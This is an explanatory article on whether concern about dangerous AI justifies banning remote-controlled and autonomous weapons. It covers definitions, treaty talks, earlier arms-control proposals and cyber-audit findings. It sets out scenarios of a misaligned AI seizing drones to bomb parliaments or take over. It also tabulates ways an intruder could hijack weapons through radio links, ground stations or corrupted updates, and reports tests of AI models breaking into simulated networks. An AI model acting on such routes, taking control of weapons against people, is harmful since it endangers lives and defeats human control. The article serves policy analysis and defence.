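# Whether concern about dangerous AI supports banning remote-controlled and autonomous weapons

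## What are remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, and what would a ban cover?

A human operator aims and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance over a communications link. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. Armed forces already use both kinds. Humanitarian organisations and many governments want international rules for autonomous weapons, chiefly to protect civilians and to keep people answerable for killing. Some people who fear advanced AI also want rules because an AI system that turned against people could use such weapons. A few of them would extend the rules to remote-controlled weapons, arguing that an AI system able to break into computers could take over either kind.

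States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty prohibiting or restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Its November 2026 review conference ended with two more years of expert work and no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

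### One drone, three settings

A small drone armed with an explosive charge is remote-controlled when a pilot many kilometres away watches video from its camera, steers it by radio, chooses a truck as the target and fires. It is still remote-controlled if it holds its altitude or finds its way home by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers only two functions when deciding whether a weapon is autonomous: selecting a target and applying force to it. Under the definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), software that only navigates, or that "locks on" to a target someone has already chosen, does not make a weapon autonomous.

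If the drone also has image-recognition software, its computer can mark a shape on the pilot's screen as a probable truck, and the pilot approves the strike or calls it off. Specialists describe this as having a human "in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the US Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The drone is still remote-controlled, because it fires only on a command sent over the link. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, were close to the limit of this category. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each quadcopter could correct its flight after losing the radio signal, rank targets with its own computer vision and detonate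 on impact.

In the last setting, the pilot launches the drone towards an area without choosing a specific target. The user supplies a target profile, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and the drone attacks when its sensors detect a match. The user therefore does not know in advance which object the drone will strike, or exactly when and where. Ukrainian intelligence attributes this ability to the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to dive into) that Russia deployed in February 2025. A supervisor may watch and be able to veto the attack, which specialists call having a human "on the loop". The weapon still counts as autonomous because it attacks unless somebody intervenes.

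Armies have a reason to want drones that need no radio link to an operator, because these drones keep working when the enemy jams the signal. Jones noted this in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a statement by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety organisation that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### A boundary made of software and habit

The same airframe can support all three settings. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells drones under the name Altius that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission unaided. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. So a design choice and an operating procedure keep the Altius out of the autonomous category, and both can change without anyone building a new drone.

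The same uncertainty applies to a much-discussed case from Libya. A 2021 UN report described government forces using the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that description and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

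Even the phrase "selected by an operator" can be read broadly. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. US policy is unclear on whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, software does much of the selecting instead of a person.

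Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US rules do not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often say they do. The relevant directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard. Practice may soon change too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a US military targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which can be true because the doctrine concerns future systems.

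Neither remote control nor autonomy requires advanced AI. Remote control needs a radio link and a pilot, and the United States flew armed Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan long before modern language models. Autonomous weapons can be even simpler. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a person lays the mine but a footstep or a passing ship sets it off. It also counts certain modes of the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, and of the systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, homes in on radar signals and destroys the transmitters. AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise and can make its behaviour harder to predict, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would also cover some very simple machines that a halt to AI research would not remove.

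### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Roughly, this means a person must understand what the weapon will do, decide to use it and be able to stop it. Jones conceded in 2020 that the meaning of "meaningful" was still under discussion, and governments have since proposed other wordings without agreeing on one. US officials told the UN in 2016 that they had deliberately left their own standard vague because the right degree of judgement varies with the circumstances. The CCW expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". After the group adopted its final report in September 2026, Russia maintained that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review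 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

The standard does not fit the three settings well. A pilot who has two seconds to approve a marked shape may understand very little of what is about to happen, while a commander who releases an autonomous weapon against warships for one hour in a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic may understand a good deal. The ICRC holds that lawful use depends on tight limits like these, because the commander has to judge every strike the weapon might make before releasing it.

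The standard does not depend on distance. A drone pilot on another continent can satisfy even a strict version of it, and Jones exempted the drones then in use because, to FLI's knowledge, all of them had a human in the loop. A rule about how well the pilot understands the target does little for someone who fears that an intruder will take over the link between pilot and drone.

### Four things "dangerous AI" can mean

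People who call AI dangerous in this debate have several different events in mind, and weapons play a different part in each.

A misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might attack people. The blog essay *If you are worried about dangerous AI*, which argues for the widest ban, describes an AI that bombs the White House or the European Parliament because it expects that destroying them will help it achieve some other goal. The most extreme outcome is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over people against their will. In such attacks, the AI would use weapons it had seized. The weapons would not need to be intelligent themselves, but the AI would need a way to gain control of them.

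Mass killing by people is a different problem, because the AI does what its users want. Jones warned that small, cheap autonomous drones could let a handful of people do disproportionate harm and pick victims by age, gender, ethnicity or politics. The UN human rights office has cautioned that weapons of this kind could reach armed groups and criminal organisations, Anews reported. Autonomy matters a great deal here because somebody must aim and fire each remote-controlled weapon, so the number of willing operators limits the number of attacks.

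A few people might also use AI to seize or keep power in their own country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. *If you are worried about dangerous AI* relies on the same check, in the hope that a human pilot would refuse to bomb their own seat of government, however plausible the orders sounded. That example concerns a hostile AI or a malicious outsider, but refusal would matter just as much if the orders came from a president who had lost an election. A fleet of autonomous drones built to obey its commander would not refuse in either case.

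Autonomous weapons could also start an unintended war through machine error. Jones argued that they act faster than people can intervene, and that each side has a motive to make its weapons hard for the other to predict. If two such forces were in close contact, a misreading could lead to a battle before any officer was aware of it.

A rule may prevent one of these events but not another. If a person must approve every shot, two fleets cannot start a battle within seconds, but an AI that has taken control of the communications link can send the approval itself.

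### The bans on offer

*If you are worried about dangerous AI* proposes the widest ban, a comprehensive treaty against remote-controlled and autonomous weapons that would let only humans at the site drop bombs or fire guns. The treaty would prohibit the drone in all three settings but allow a manned bomber. The essay expresses doubt that states will agree and offers a fallback of small arsenals, weapons that people must arm by hand, command chains made as hard to hack as possible, and stricter oversight of purchases. The essay names drones and artillery but defines neither category of weapon, and the ban's scope depends heavily on those definitions. For example, a cruise missile that its crew can redirect in flight also takes commands over a network, so it might count as remote-controlled.

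A ban on all autonomous weapons, which Jones gave as FLI's preferred outcome in 2020, would leave the first two settings legal. FLI defined an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without meaningful human control, and it excluded missile defence because the target is not human. Under the ICRC's definition, the same ban would also prohibit warships' automatic defences, which hardly anyone objects to.

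This difficulty helps explain the appeal of the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. For the rest, it wants limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and on use near civilians, along with a human supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off. Under these rules, an autonomous drone that targets people would be illegal, while one that targets tanks could be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a town.

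Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, would ban nearly the same weapons, those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. FLI has also argued for banning lethal anti-personnel weapons while treating some weapons that attack vehicles more leniently. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked states for a new CCW protocol that follows the two-tier pattern.

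States have not gone that far, even in a draft. The draft before the CCW's experts in August 2026 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC (2026) read this provision as putting an existing prohibition into practice, and in the same month urged the experts to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. No version of the two-tier approach covers remotely piloted drones.

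The narrowest option would require only that a human, never a machine, decide on any use of nuclear weapons. It would not cover conventional weapons, so armed drones would remain legal in all three settings. It would also allow remote control of nuclear weapons, because a human decision can be sent over a network. *If you are worried about dangerous AI* is stricter, and puts nuclear weapons at the top of its list of arms that nobody should ever be able to operate remotely.

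## Why would fear of a hostile AI count against remote-controlled weapons too?

The case for including remote-controlled weapons comes from *If you are worried about dangerous AI*, a short essay in the Substack newsletter AI Horizon. The text gives no date or author's name. It probably dates from 2023, because the writer recalls that AI safety was a fringe topic "merely a year ago" and mentions Turkish and Iranian drones in the war in Ukraine.

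The writer has doubts about the usual remedies. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, seems valuable to the writer but unlikely to be enough. Heavy regulation could hold up useful improvements, such as chatbots that make fewer things up. The writer therefore looks for something people could do now that would limit the damage if a hostile AI appeared anyway. The argument runs roughly as follows:

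1. Within about ten years there could be AI systems that make long-term plans, do almost any computer task better than the average person, and are very good at hacking.
2. Such a system might attack people, either because a malicious user told it to or because the attack would help it achieve some other goal.
3. It could take over weapons that people control through computer networks, whether the weapons are remote-controlled or autonomous.
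4. People standing next to a weapon would refuse an absurd order, such as an order to bomb their own parliament.
5. So an attack would be much less likely to succeed if only people on site could drop bombs or fire guns.

The writer claims only that superhuman AI might arrive that soon, not that it is likely to. This is partly out of humility, since the writer would not have predicted the current state of AI ten years earlier. A precaution against an unlikely disaster can still be worthwhile if the disaster is bad enough and the precaution's drawbacks are small enough. But the writer does not estimate the probability or the drawbacks.

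The essay also contains no evidence about hacking or refusals. The parliament example makes refusal look easier than it might be. A pilot would recognise the building, but an artillery crew given map coordinates for a target 20 kilometres away might not know what is there, and so might see no reason to refuse the order.

### The parity claim

The writer holds that "for AI safety concerns, autonomous and remote controlled weapons are equivalent." Under this parity claim, the two kinds of weapon are equally dangerous once an AI can break into computer systems. The claim conflicts with most of the debate about autonomous weapons, where remote control is considered the safe option because a person decides whether to kill.

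The human operator of a remote-controlled drone gives no protection if an AI breaks into the control station and sends the commands instead. With an autonomous drone, the AI would change the target profile or the search area before launch, and the drone would then attack the wrong things by itself. The two attacks require different access, but either can give the AI a working weapon.

The need for pilots limits human attackers, but it might not limit an AI. If the AI could pilot a thousand drones at once, a remote-controlled fleet would be about as useful to it as an autonomous one. The AI might also make the drones autonomous by installing targeting software on them.

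Still, the two kinds of weapon are unlikely to pose exactly the same risk. A remote-controlled drone needs a working radio link, and defenders who realise that someone has hijacked it can jam that link. Jamming would not stop a drone that finds its own targets. Pilots may also notice quickly when their drone stops responding to commands, whereas nobody may be watching an autonomous one. On the other hand, an intruder cannot hijack an autonomous drone in flight if it accepts no messages after launch.

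Which weapon is easier to misuse therefore depends on its design. But the essay's conclusion only requires remote-controlled weapons to be dangerous enough that banning autonomous weapons alone would leave much of the problem in place. This is plausible if the hacking premise is true, because an army that had to give up autonomous drones could keep the same airframes and train more pilots.

### The "sword-arm" of a rogue AI

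The same fear led to a narrower proposal on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about advanced AI post. In *Limit intelligent weapons*, Pfeifer wants the world to stop building "intelligent machines that are designed to kill people". Pfeifer accepts that such machines may kill more precisely and keep soldiers out of danger, but thinks these benefits do not justify the risk that the machines will turn against the people they were meant to protect. An AI that became malicious could attack by coordinating a takeover of drone swarms, robot dogs with guns and AI-piloted fighter jets.

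In the discussion under the post, Pfeifer compared the weapons to a warrior's "sword-arm". A reasoning model would supply the brains, and people trying to regain control would first have to disarm it. In one of Pfeifer's scenarios, a chatbot falls into a bad loop, perhaps because of a joke, and sets out to destroy humanity. It writes a program that an unsuspecting user installs. The program creates a smaller model, which spreads its instructions through other machines until they reach autonomous weapons. Pfeifer expected the damage to be proportional to the power and intelligence of those weapons.

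Pfeifer starts with weapons because they can destroy a city in a day, while economic or social manipulation takes months. A slow operation that depends on human helpers gives people more chances to notice it. This adds to the AI Horizon argument, because a crew on site can report a strange order as well as refuse it, and the report might expose the AI before it tries again elsewhere.

But the sword-arm comparison does not fit a limit on *intelligent* weapons very well, because an arm does not need a brain of its own. If the fear is that an AI will seize a weapon, the weapon's own intelligence is the wrong thing to limit. When the AI does the planning and aiming, a simple drone that obeys radio commands may serve it nearly as well as one that recognises targets. A commenter on Pfeifer's post similarly argued that nobody will stop a superintelligence by leaving target recognition out of military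 hardware, and concluded that such hardware has essentially no bearing on the danger from misaligned AI. The AI Horizon writer would instead extend the ban to the simple drones.

### What the fallbacks would do

The AI Horizon writer's fallback measures would help to different degrees. A small arsenal would limit how many weapons an AI could seize at once. Closer oversight of purchases would make it harder for the arsenal to grow without anyone outside the military noticing.

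The most concrete measure is to require that weapons be armed by hand. If a soldier has to fit the warhead, an AI in the base's computers might be able to fly a drone out of its hangar but could not bomb anything with it. Manual arming would protect a peacetime arsenal much better than a wartime one, because an army at war keeps many weapons armed and ready. The soldier also has to know that the order to arm is genuine, which is why the AI Horizon essay pairs manual arming with secure command chains.

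The writer also wants stricter rules for more destructive weapons. This makes sense for a missile that can destroy a city. It works less well for small drones, because each one would face light rules even though a thousand of them together could do more damage than a single bomber. The rules would have to be based on the combined destructive power of all the drones that one intruder could reach.

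The writer urges governments to act early, before armies have spent large sums and become harder to persuade. He or she describes existing arsenals as very limited, but concedes that with American, Turkish and Iranian drones, the world was already well into the age of remote-controlled weapons. The easiest time to act may therefore have been passing when the essay was written. The writer also favours stronger protection for financial systems and communications networks, but would start with weapons.

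### How much risk would a ban remove?

Neither the AI Horizon writer nor Pfeifer puts numbers on the argument. A simple formula shows which quantities matter:

Risk removed = h × a × c × (s1 − s0)

Here h is the chance that a hostile AI arises, a is the chance that such an AI can take over existing weapons, and c is the share of those weapons that a ban removes. The AI's chance of success is s1 if it has the weapons and s0 if it does not, so s1 − s0 is the advantage the weapons give it.

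The following numbers are invented, and only illustrate how the formula behaves. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a hostile AI and a 50% chance that it can take over weapons. A ban removes half of the weapons, and having them would raise the AI's chance of success by 20 percentage points, say from 40% to 60%. Then:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.0025

The ban lowers the total risk by 0.25 percentage points, or 1 in 400. That would be a large benefit if the AI's success means the end of human control over the world. If the weapons raise the AI's chance of success by only 1 point, perhaps because it has other ways to win, the ban lowers the total risk by 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000.

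Being more afraid of AI does not necessarily make the ban more attractive, because the ban's benefit also depends on how much the weapons would add to a hostile AI's chances. Under the formula, the benefit is 0.25 percentage points for someone who is certain that a hostile AI will arise but thinks weapons add only 1 point to its chances. It is the same for someone who puts the chance of a hostile AI at 5% and thinks weapons add 20 points. Two people can therefore agree about the ban while disagreeing widely about how likely a hostile AI is, or the reverse.

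How much remote-controlled weapons would help a hostile AI also depends on its goal. Armed drones near a capital could greatly raise its chance of bombing a particular parliament, but they might be only one of many routes to lasting control over humanity. The AI Horizon example concerns a bombing, so it would be a mistake to apply its large value of s1 − s0 to an AI takeover.

The formula is too simple, partly because it treats a and s1 − s0 as independent when they probably move in opposite directions. An AI capable enough to seize an army's drones is likely to be capable of other things too, so the drones may make less difference to it than they would to a less capable AI.

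Multiplying by c also assumes that removing half the weapons removes half the advantage. If an AI needs 1,000 drones and a ban cuts the number within its reach from 20,000 to 10,000, the ban achieves almost nothing. The AI could also use the weapons of any country that had refused to sign. On the other hand, a failed attack can still kill thousands of people, and the formula leaves out any reduction in those deaths due to a ban.

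Most importantly, the formula has no term for the harm a ban would do. A ban would force soldiers who now fire from a distance back within range of the enemy. It would also take weapons away from people defending themselves, possibly against the AI itself. Pfeifer relied on such a defence when a commenter suggested that an AI could gain power by making money, replying that a government with enough weapons to destroy the offending machines could counter it. Some of those weapons might well be remote-controlled.

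### Earlier proposals to limit remote-controlled weapons

Academics proposed limits on remotely operated weapons more than a decade before the AI Horizon essay, mostly because they feared these weapons would make war more likely. In *Predators or Plowshares?*, Sparrow (2009) argued that the common complaint that killing from a distance is too easy was not a sufficient reason for limits. Militaries already shelled coasts from ships miles offshore and bombed whole areas from B-52s, also with little contact with the victims.

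The philosopher Sparrow was more worried about the decision to go to war. Governments may be more willing to start wars if they can fight without losing their own soldiers. Drones that can stay in the air for very long periods could also wait just outside a rival's airspace, leaving the rival little time to work out whether an attack had begun. The rival would then have a strong reason to mobilise, perhaps in error. If each side sent drones to shadow the other's, an accident between the drones could start a war that neither government wanted.

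He therefore proposed limiting the range and mission duration of unmanned weapons. If states would not accept these limits, he wanted them to keep armed drones away from other countries' territory in peacetime, or at least to limit the destructive power of long-range systems. He also expected attacks on communications links to push armies from remote control towards autonomy.

In September 2009 Sparrow and three other founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) set out an agenda based on these concerns. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for discussion of banning autonomous weapons and limiting the range and armament of unmanned systems with a "man in the loop". It also proposed discussing a ban on arming any unmanned system with nuclear weapons.

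The Berlin Statement, adopted by an expert workshop in 2010, went further and called for prohibiting autonomous weapons and restricting remote-controlled ("tele-operated") ones. States would have to limit the range, payload, endurance and number of their armed remote-controlled vehicles, and restrict weapons below a minimum size. The signatories feared that both kinds of weapon would speed up warfare, undermine existing arms control and destabilise whole regions. They also thought that one-sided remote warfare would encourage enemies to retaliate against civilians in the countries that practised it. According to ICRAC, the statement passed by majority vote, and participants disagreed about the underlying ethics and politics as well as the wording.

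Steve Wright, one of the signatories, told the *Guardian* (2010) that arms fairs were already full of drones and that "it's naive to think they will remain in the hands of governments."

Jürgen Altmann, another founder of the committee, helped draft the Berlin Statement but preferred a ban on all new uncrewed armed vehicles. He doubted that the United States, Britain and Israel would give up drones they were already using. His second choice was to cap the numbers of remote-controlled weapons and ban all uncrewed vehicles smaller than roughly 20 to 50 centimetres, armed or not, because these would be ideal for terrorists and very hard for inspectors to find.

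The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was a precedent for Altmann's ceilings. It capped each country's combat aircraft, attack helicopters and tanks, and its negotiators deliberately defined these weapons without regard to whether anyone was on board. An armed drone could therefore count against the limit for combat aircraft. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, but governments did once accept numerical limits that covered some remote-controlled weapons.

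None of these proposals was based on the fear that an AI would hijack the weapons. The Berlin Statement comes closest to this fear when it warns about "surrender to an armed, autonomous technology", but that warning concerns machines that people have allowed to make decisions about force. Some of the limits would still help against a hijacker. Fewer drones with smaller payloads would give an AI less to seize, as would the small arsenals in the AI Horizon fallback. But Sparrow's buffer zones around foreign territory would not protect a government if its own drones were hijacked and used to attack its capital.

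### Remote control as the accepted alternative

Most campaigners against autonomous weapons do not ask for limits on remote control. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the robot arms control committee and endorsed the Berlin Statement, told the online magazine Inverse that the proposed ban on autonomous weapons probably would not cover remotely operated ones. He cared about meaningful human control over each attack. For a remote-controlled tank, he wanted to know how much information the operator has, how many tanks they supervise and how well they understand the situation from a distance.

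The Future of Life Institute and the ICRC's statement to governments in the CCW, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also emphasize autonomy in the use of force.

These campaigners would consider the problem largely solved if an army replaced its autonomous drones with piloted ones, provided that the pilots understood what they were attacking. But if the parity claim is even roughly right, a hostile AI would still have about as many weapons to seize.

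## Could an AI take over armed drones, and would human operators stop it?

An intruder who breaks into a military network may only be able to read what it carries, such as a drone's video, or disrupt it so that nobody can use the drone. The attack in *If you are worried about dangerous AI* requires control of the weapon itself, because the AI has to send an armed drone to a place of its own choosing and make it fire. There is plenty of public evidence of people spying on military systems or disrupting them, but very little of anyone taking over a weapon.

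### Where an intruder could get in

An intruder could attack the radio link, the ground station from which people plan and fly missions, or the software that manufacturers and maintenance staff install. The intruder could also send false orders to the staff. The effect of each attack depends on whether the weapon has a crew, a remote pilot or neither.

| Route | Crewed aircraft | Remote-controlled drone | Autonomous drone |
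|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Jamming cuts the crew off from headquarters, but they can still fly and choose whether to fire | Jamming stops attacks; forged commands could steer the drone and fire its weapons | Little effect after launch if the drone accepts no messages |
| Ground station | False mission plans and target coordinates | Direct control of flight and weapons | A false target profile or search area before launch |
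| Software and updates | False instrument readings, or an aircraft that will not fly | A drone that ignores its pilot or obeys somebody else | A drone that attacks the wrong things, with nobody approving each attack |
| Orders to staff | The intruder must fool the crew | The intruder must fool the pilot, unless it already controls the ground station | The intruder must fool whoever launches the drone, but nobody after that |

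Jamming the radio link to a drone is much easier than taking the link over. Armies normally encrypt the commands they send to drones, so a forged command works only if the intruder has the right keys. The ground station already has those keys, which makes it a more valuable target than the radio signal. A drone cannot distinguish its usual pilot from an intruder using the station's computer.

The parity claim is therefore roughly right for an attacker inside the ground station, but wrong for one with only a radio transmitter. False navigation signals are a partial exception, since they can mislead any aircraft that relies on satellite navigation.

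An intruder who can alter software probably gains more from an autonomous fleet than from a remotely piloted one, because no pilot would notice a drone behaving abnormally. Target-recognition software also needs regular updates as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, and one corrupted update could reach every drone that uses it.

An early opinion piece, Defense One's *Why Humans Need To Ban Artificially Intelligent Weapons* (2015), based its case for a ban on this weakness. It did not condemn all AI weapons as immoral, but predicted that people would make them far more brutal with modifications easily found online. It argued that repurposing such a machine would be much easier than repurposing a nuclear reactor. The argument has less force against remote-controlled weapons, because their software does not choose the targets.

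An army that switches from piloted to autonomous drones no longer has to protect a radio link throughout the attack or depend on a pilot's consent. But it has to trust the code, the people who wrote it and every computer that handled it on the way to the drone.

### Drones that outsiders have watched, jammed or captured

In 2009 US forces discovered that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from Predator drones. The aircraft were sending the video unencrypted, so the militants could pick it up with cheap commercial software, but they could not fly the drones.

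Two years later, malware infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where American crews fly armed drones over other continents. The Air Force said it was a common password-stealing program that had infected a stand-alone support network, and that pilots had kept control of their aircraft throughout. The infection did no known damage to any mission, but it showed that ordinary malware could reach a network the Air Force considered separate.

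Iran may have come closer to taking control of a drone. In December 2011 it displayed an RQ-170, an unarmed American stealth drone, almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that specialists had cut the drone's link and used false navigation signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence does not establish which account is correct. University of Texas researchers showed in 2012 that false GPS signals could push a small civilian drone off course. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are harder to fake.

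Jamming has since become routine in Ukraine. But no outsider fired a drone's weapons in any of these cases. Armed drones have been in use for more than 20 years, often against enemies with a strong motive to turn one on its owner, so the lack of a known success suggests that it is hard to do. This is weak evidence about a future AI, because such an AI might do the work of thousands of expert hackers around the clock, which the militants in Iraq could not. An army that lost control of an armed drone might also keep quiet about it.

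### How well protected are weapons?

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, gave a more general answer to the hacking premise in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that campaigning against autonomous weapons was a mistake. He accepted that intruders could in theory hack almost anything, but thought attacks on weapons were rare because military equipment is "generally well hardened and difficult to access" compared with civilian equipment.

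American auditors have found the hardening much less impressive. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) as its first report on the security of weapons the Pentagon was buying. Between 2012 and 2017, the Pentagon routinely found that most of the weapon systems it was developing had flaws that could wreck a mission, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018). In one test, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

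Officials often believed their weapons were secure anyway. The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* quotes the auditors as saying that officials at one defence agency expressed confidence but supported it with a list of security measures, not test results. Test teams regularly defeated such measures because they were badly set up. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons designed without enough attention to cybersecurity.

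In 1991 the US National Research Council warned of more disruption as militaries came to rely on computers and networks. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon more or less ignored this warning and at least five later ones. GAO wrote that modern forces depend on "automation and connectivity", but that both make weapons more vulnerable to cyberattack (quoted in ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities*). This gives the parity claim some support, since remote control adds connectivity and autonomy adds automation.

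The Pentagon has done more testing since the 2018 findings, but progress has been uneven. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that fewer of the largest weapons programmes than a year earlier had carried out key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones. Among programmes on a fast track intended to produce prototypes or usable weapons within five years, only four of the 19 that GAO examined had completed the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. If armies rush to buy cheap drones in the same way, they may skip the same tests.

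Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", a set of security principles under which a network verifies every user and device, including those already inside. The Pentagon wants its IT organisations to adopt these principles by 2027, but it had not yet issued separate guidance for weapons. A 2021 review recommended that the Navy write guidance on putting cybersecurity requirements into its weapons contracts. Five years later the Navy had not done so, though officials told GAO in May 2026 that they planned to.

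These newer figures measure whether programmes did their tests on schedule, not whether anyone could break in. They also combine aircraft, ships, missiles and satellites, so they cannot be used to compare the protection of armed drones with that of other weapons.

The audits undermine Bogosian's claim that military equipment is well hardened more than his claim that it is difficult to access. A weapon with many software flaws may still be safe if an intruder cannot reach it. But an army cannot completely isolate a weapon that its pilots must reach from another continent, so this protection is weakest for the remote-controlled weapons that most campaigners would not ban.

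### Crewed weapons run on software too

Bogosian's second reply was that crewed weapons can be hacked too. A fighter jet is full of electronics, and an attacker could kill many civilians by changing the coordinates in a satellite-guided bomb on a crewed aircraft. Hacking an autonomous weapon would not necessarily be worse than hacking a crewed one or a power plant.

For example, the US Air Force is giving the B-52, a crewed bomber that can carry nuclear weapons, new engines, cockpit displays and radar, and plans to fly it through the 2050s. GAO found that the engine and radar programmes each planned to leave two key cybersecurity tests until after production had started. Flaws are harder to fix then because less time and money are left before the aircraft enter service. Programme officials said their schedules balanced risk against the urgent need to replace ageing equipment.

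So a ban on remote-controlled and autonomous weapons would still leave weapons that intruders could tamper with, which weakens the case for the ban, though perhaps not by much. Someone who changes a bomb's coordinates still needs a crew to take off with it and release it within range of the new target. To hit a parliament this way, an AI would have to wait for a bombing mission near the capital or invent a convincing reason for one. If it hijacked a drone, it could choose the time and route itself, and it could then repeat the attack with other drones.

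Bogosian's comparison works better for hacking a single weapon than for taking over a fleet, which is what people worried about dangerous AI mostly have in mind.

### What AI systems can do now

When Bogosian wrote in 2017, no AI system could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Several can now, at least in tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that two newer models had since exceeded even the faster trend.

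AISI also runs longer tests on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work its way through. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Nobody was defending these small networks, and the model started with access to them. AISI cautioned that the results did not show how well models would do against real systems with defenders.

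By September, OpenAI had concluded that its GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In assessments led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI was rating its own product, but a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to delay a release and restrict access.

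Independent evidence followed on 1 December. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company with valuable commercial research. It had stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its designers had not deliberately left a way through. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still solved it in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours in one run, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

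Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 successful runs and GPT-6 Astra had 11. A typical success cost $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one. At those prices, an attacker could afford to try thousands of networks and would need only a few to have a weakness.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models helping with cyberattacks, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they had no login details. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated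 network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A drone control system is probably harder to attack than a company network, because it has specialised equipment, encrypted links and fewer outside connections, and because an AI would have seen much less public information about how it works. But people plan missions and store software on fairly ordinary computers, as the infection at Creech illustrated, so an intruder might get most of the way to a drone using the skills that AISI tests.

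AI may also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, but this is of limited use unless someone repairs the flaws quickly. Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot keep them patched. Few air forces could follow that advice for a fleet of bombers or drones during a war.

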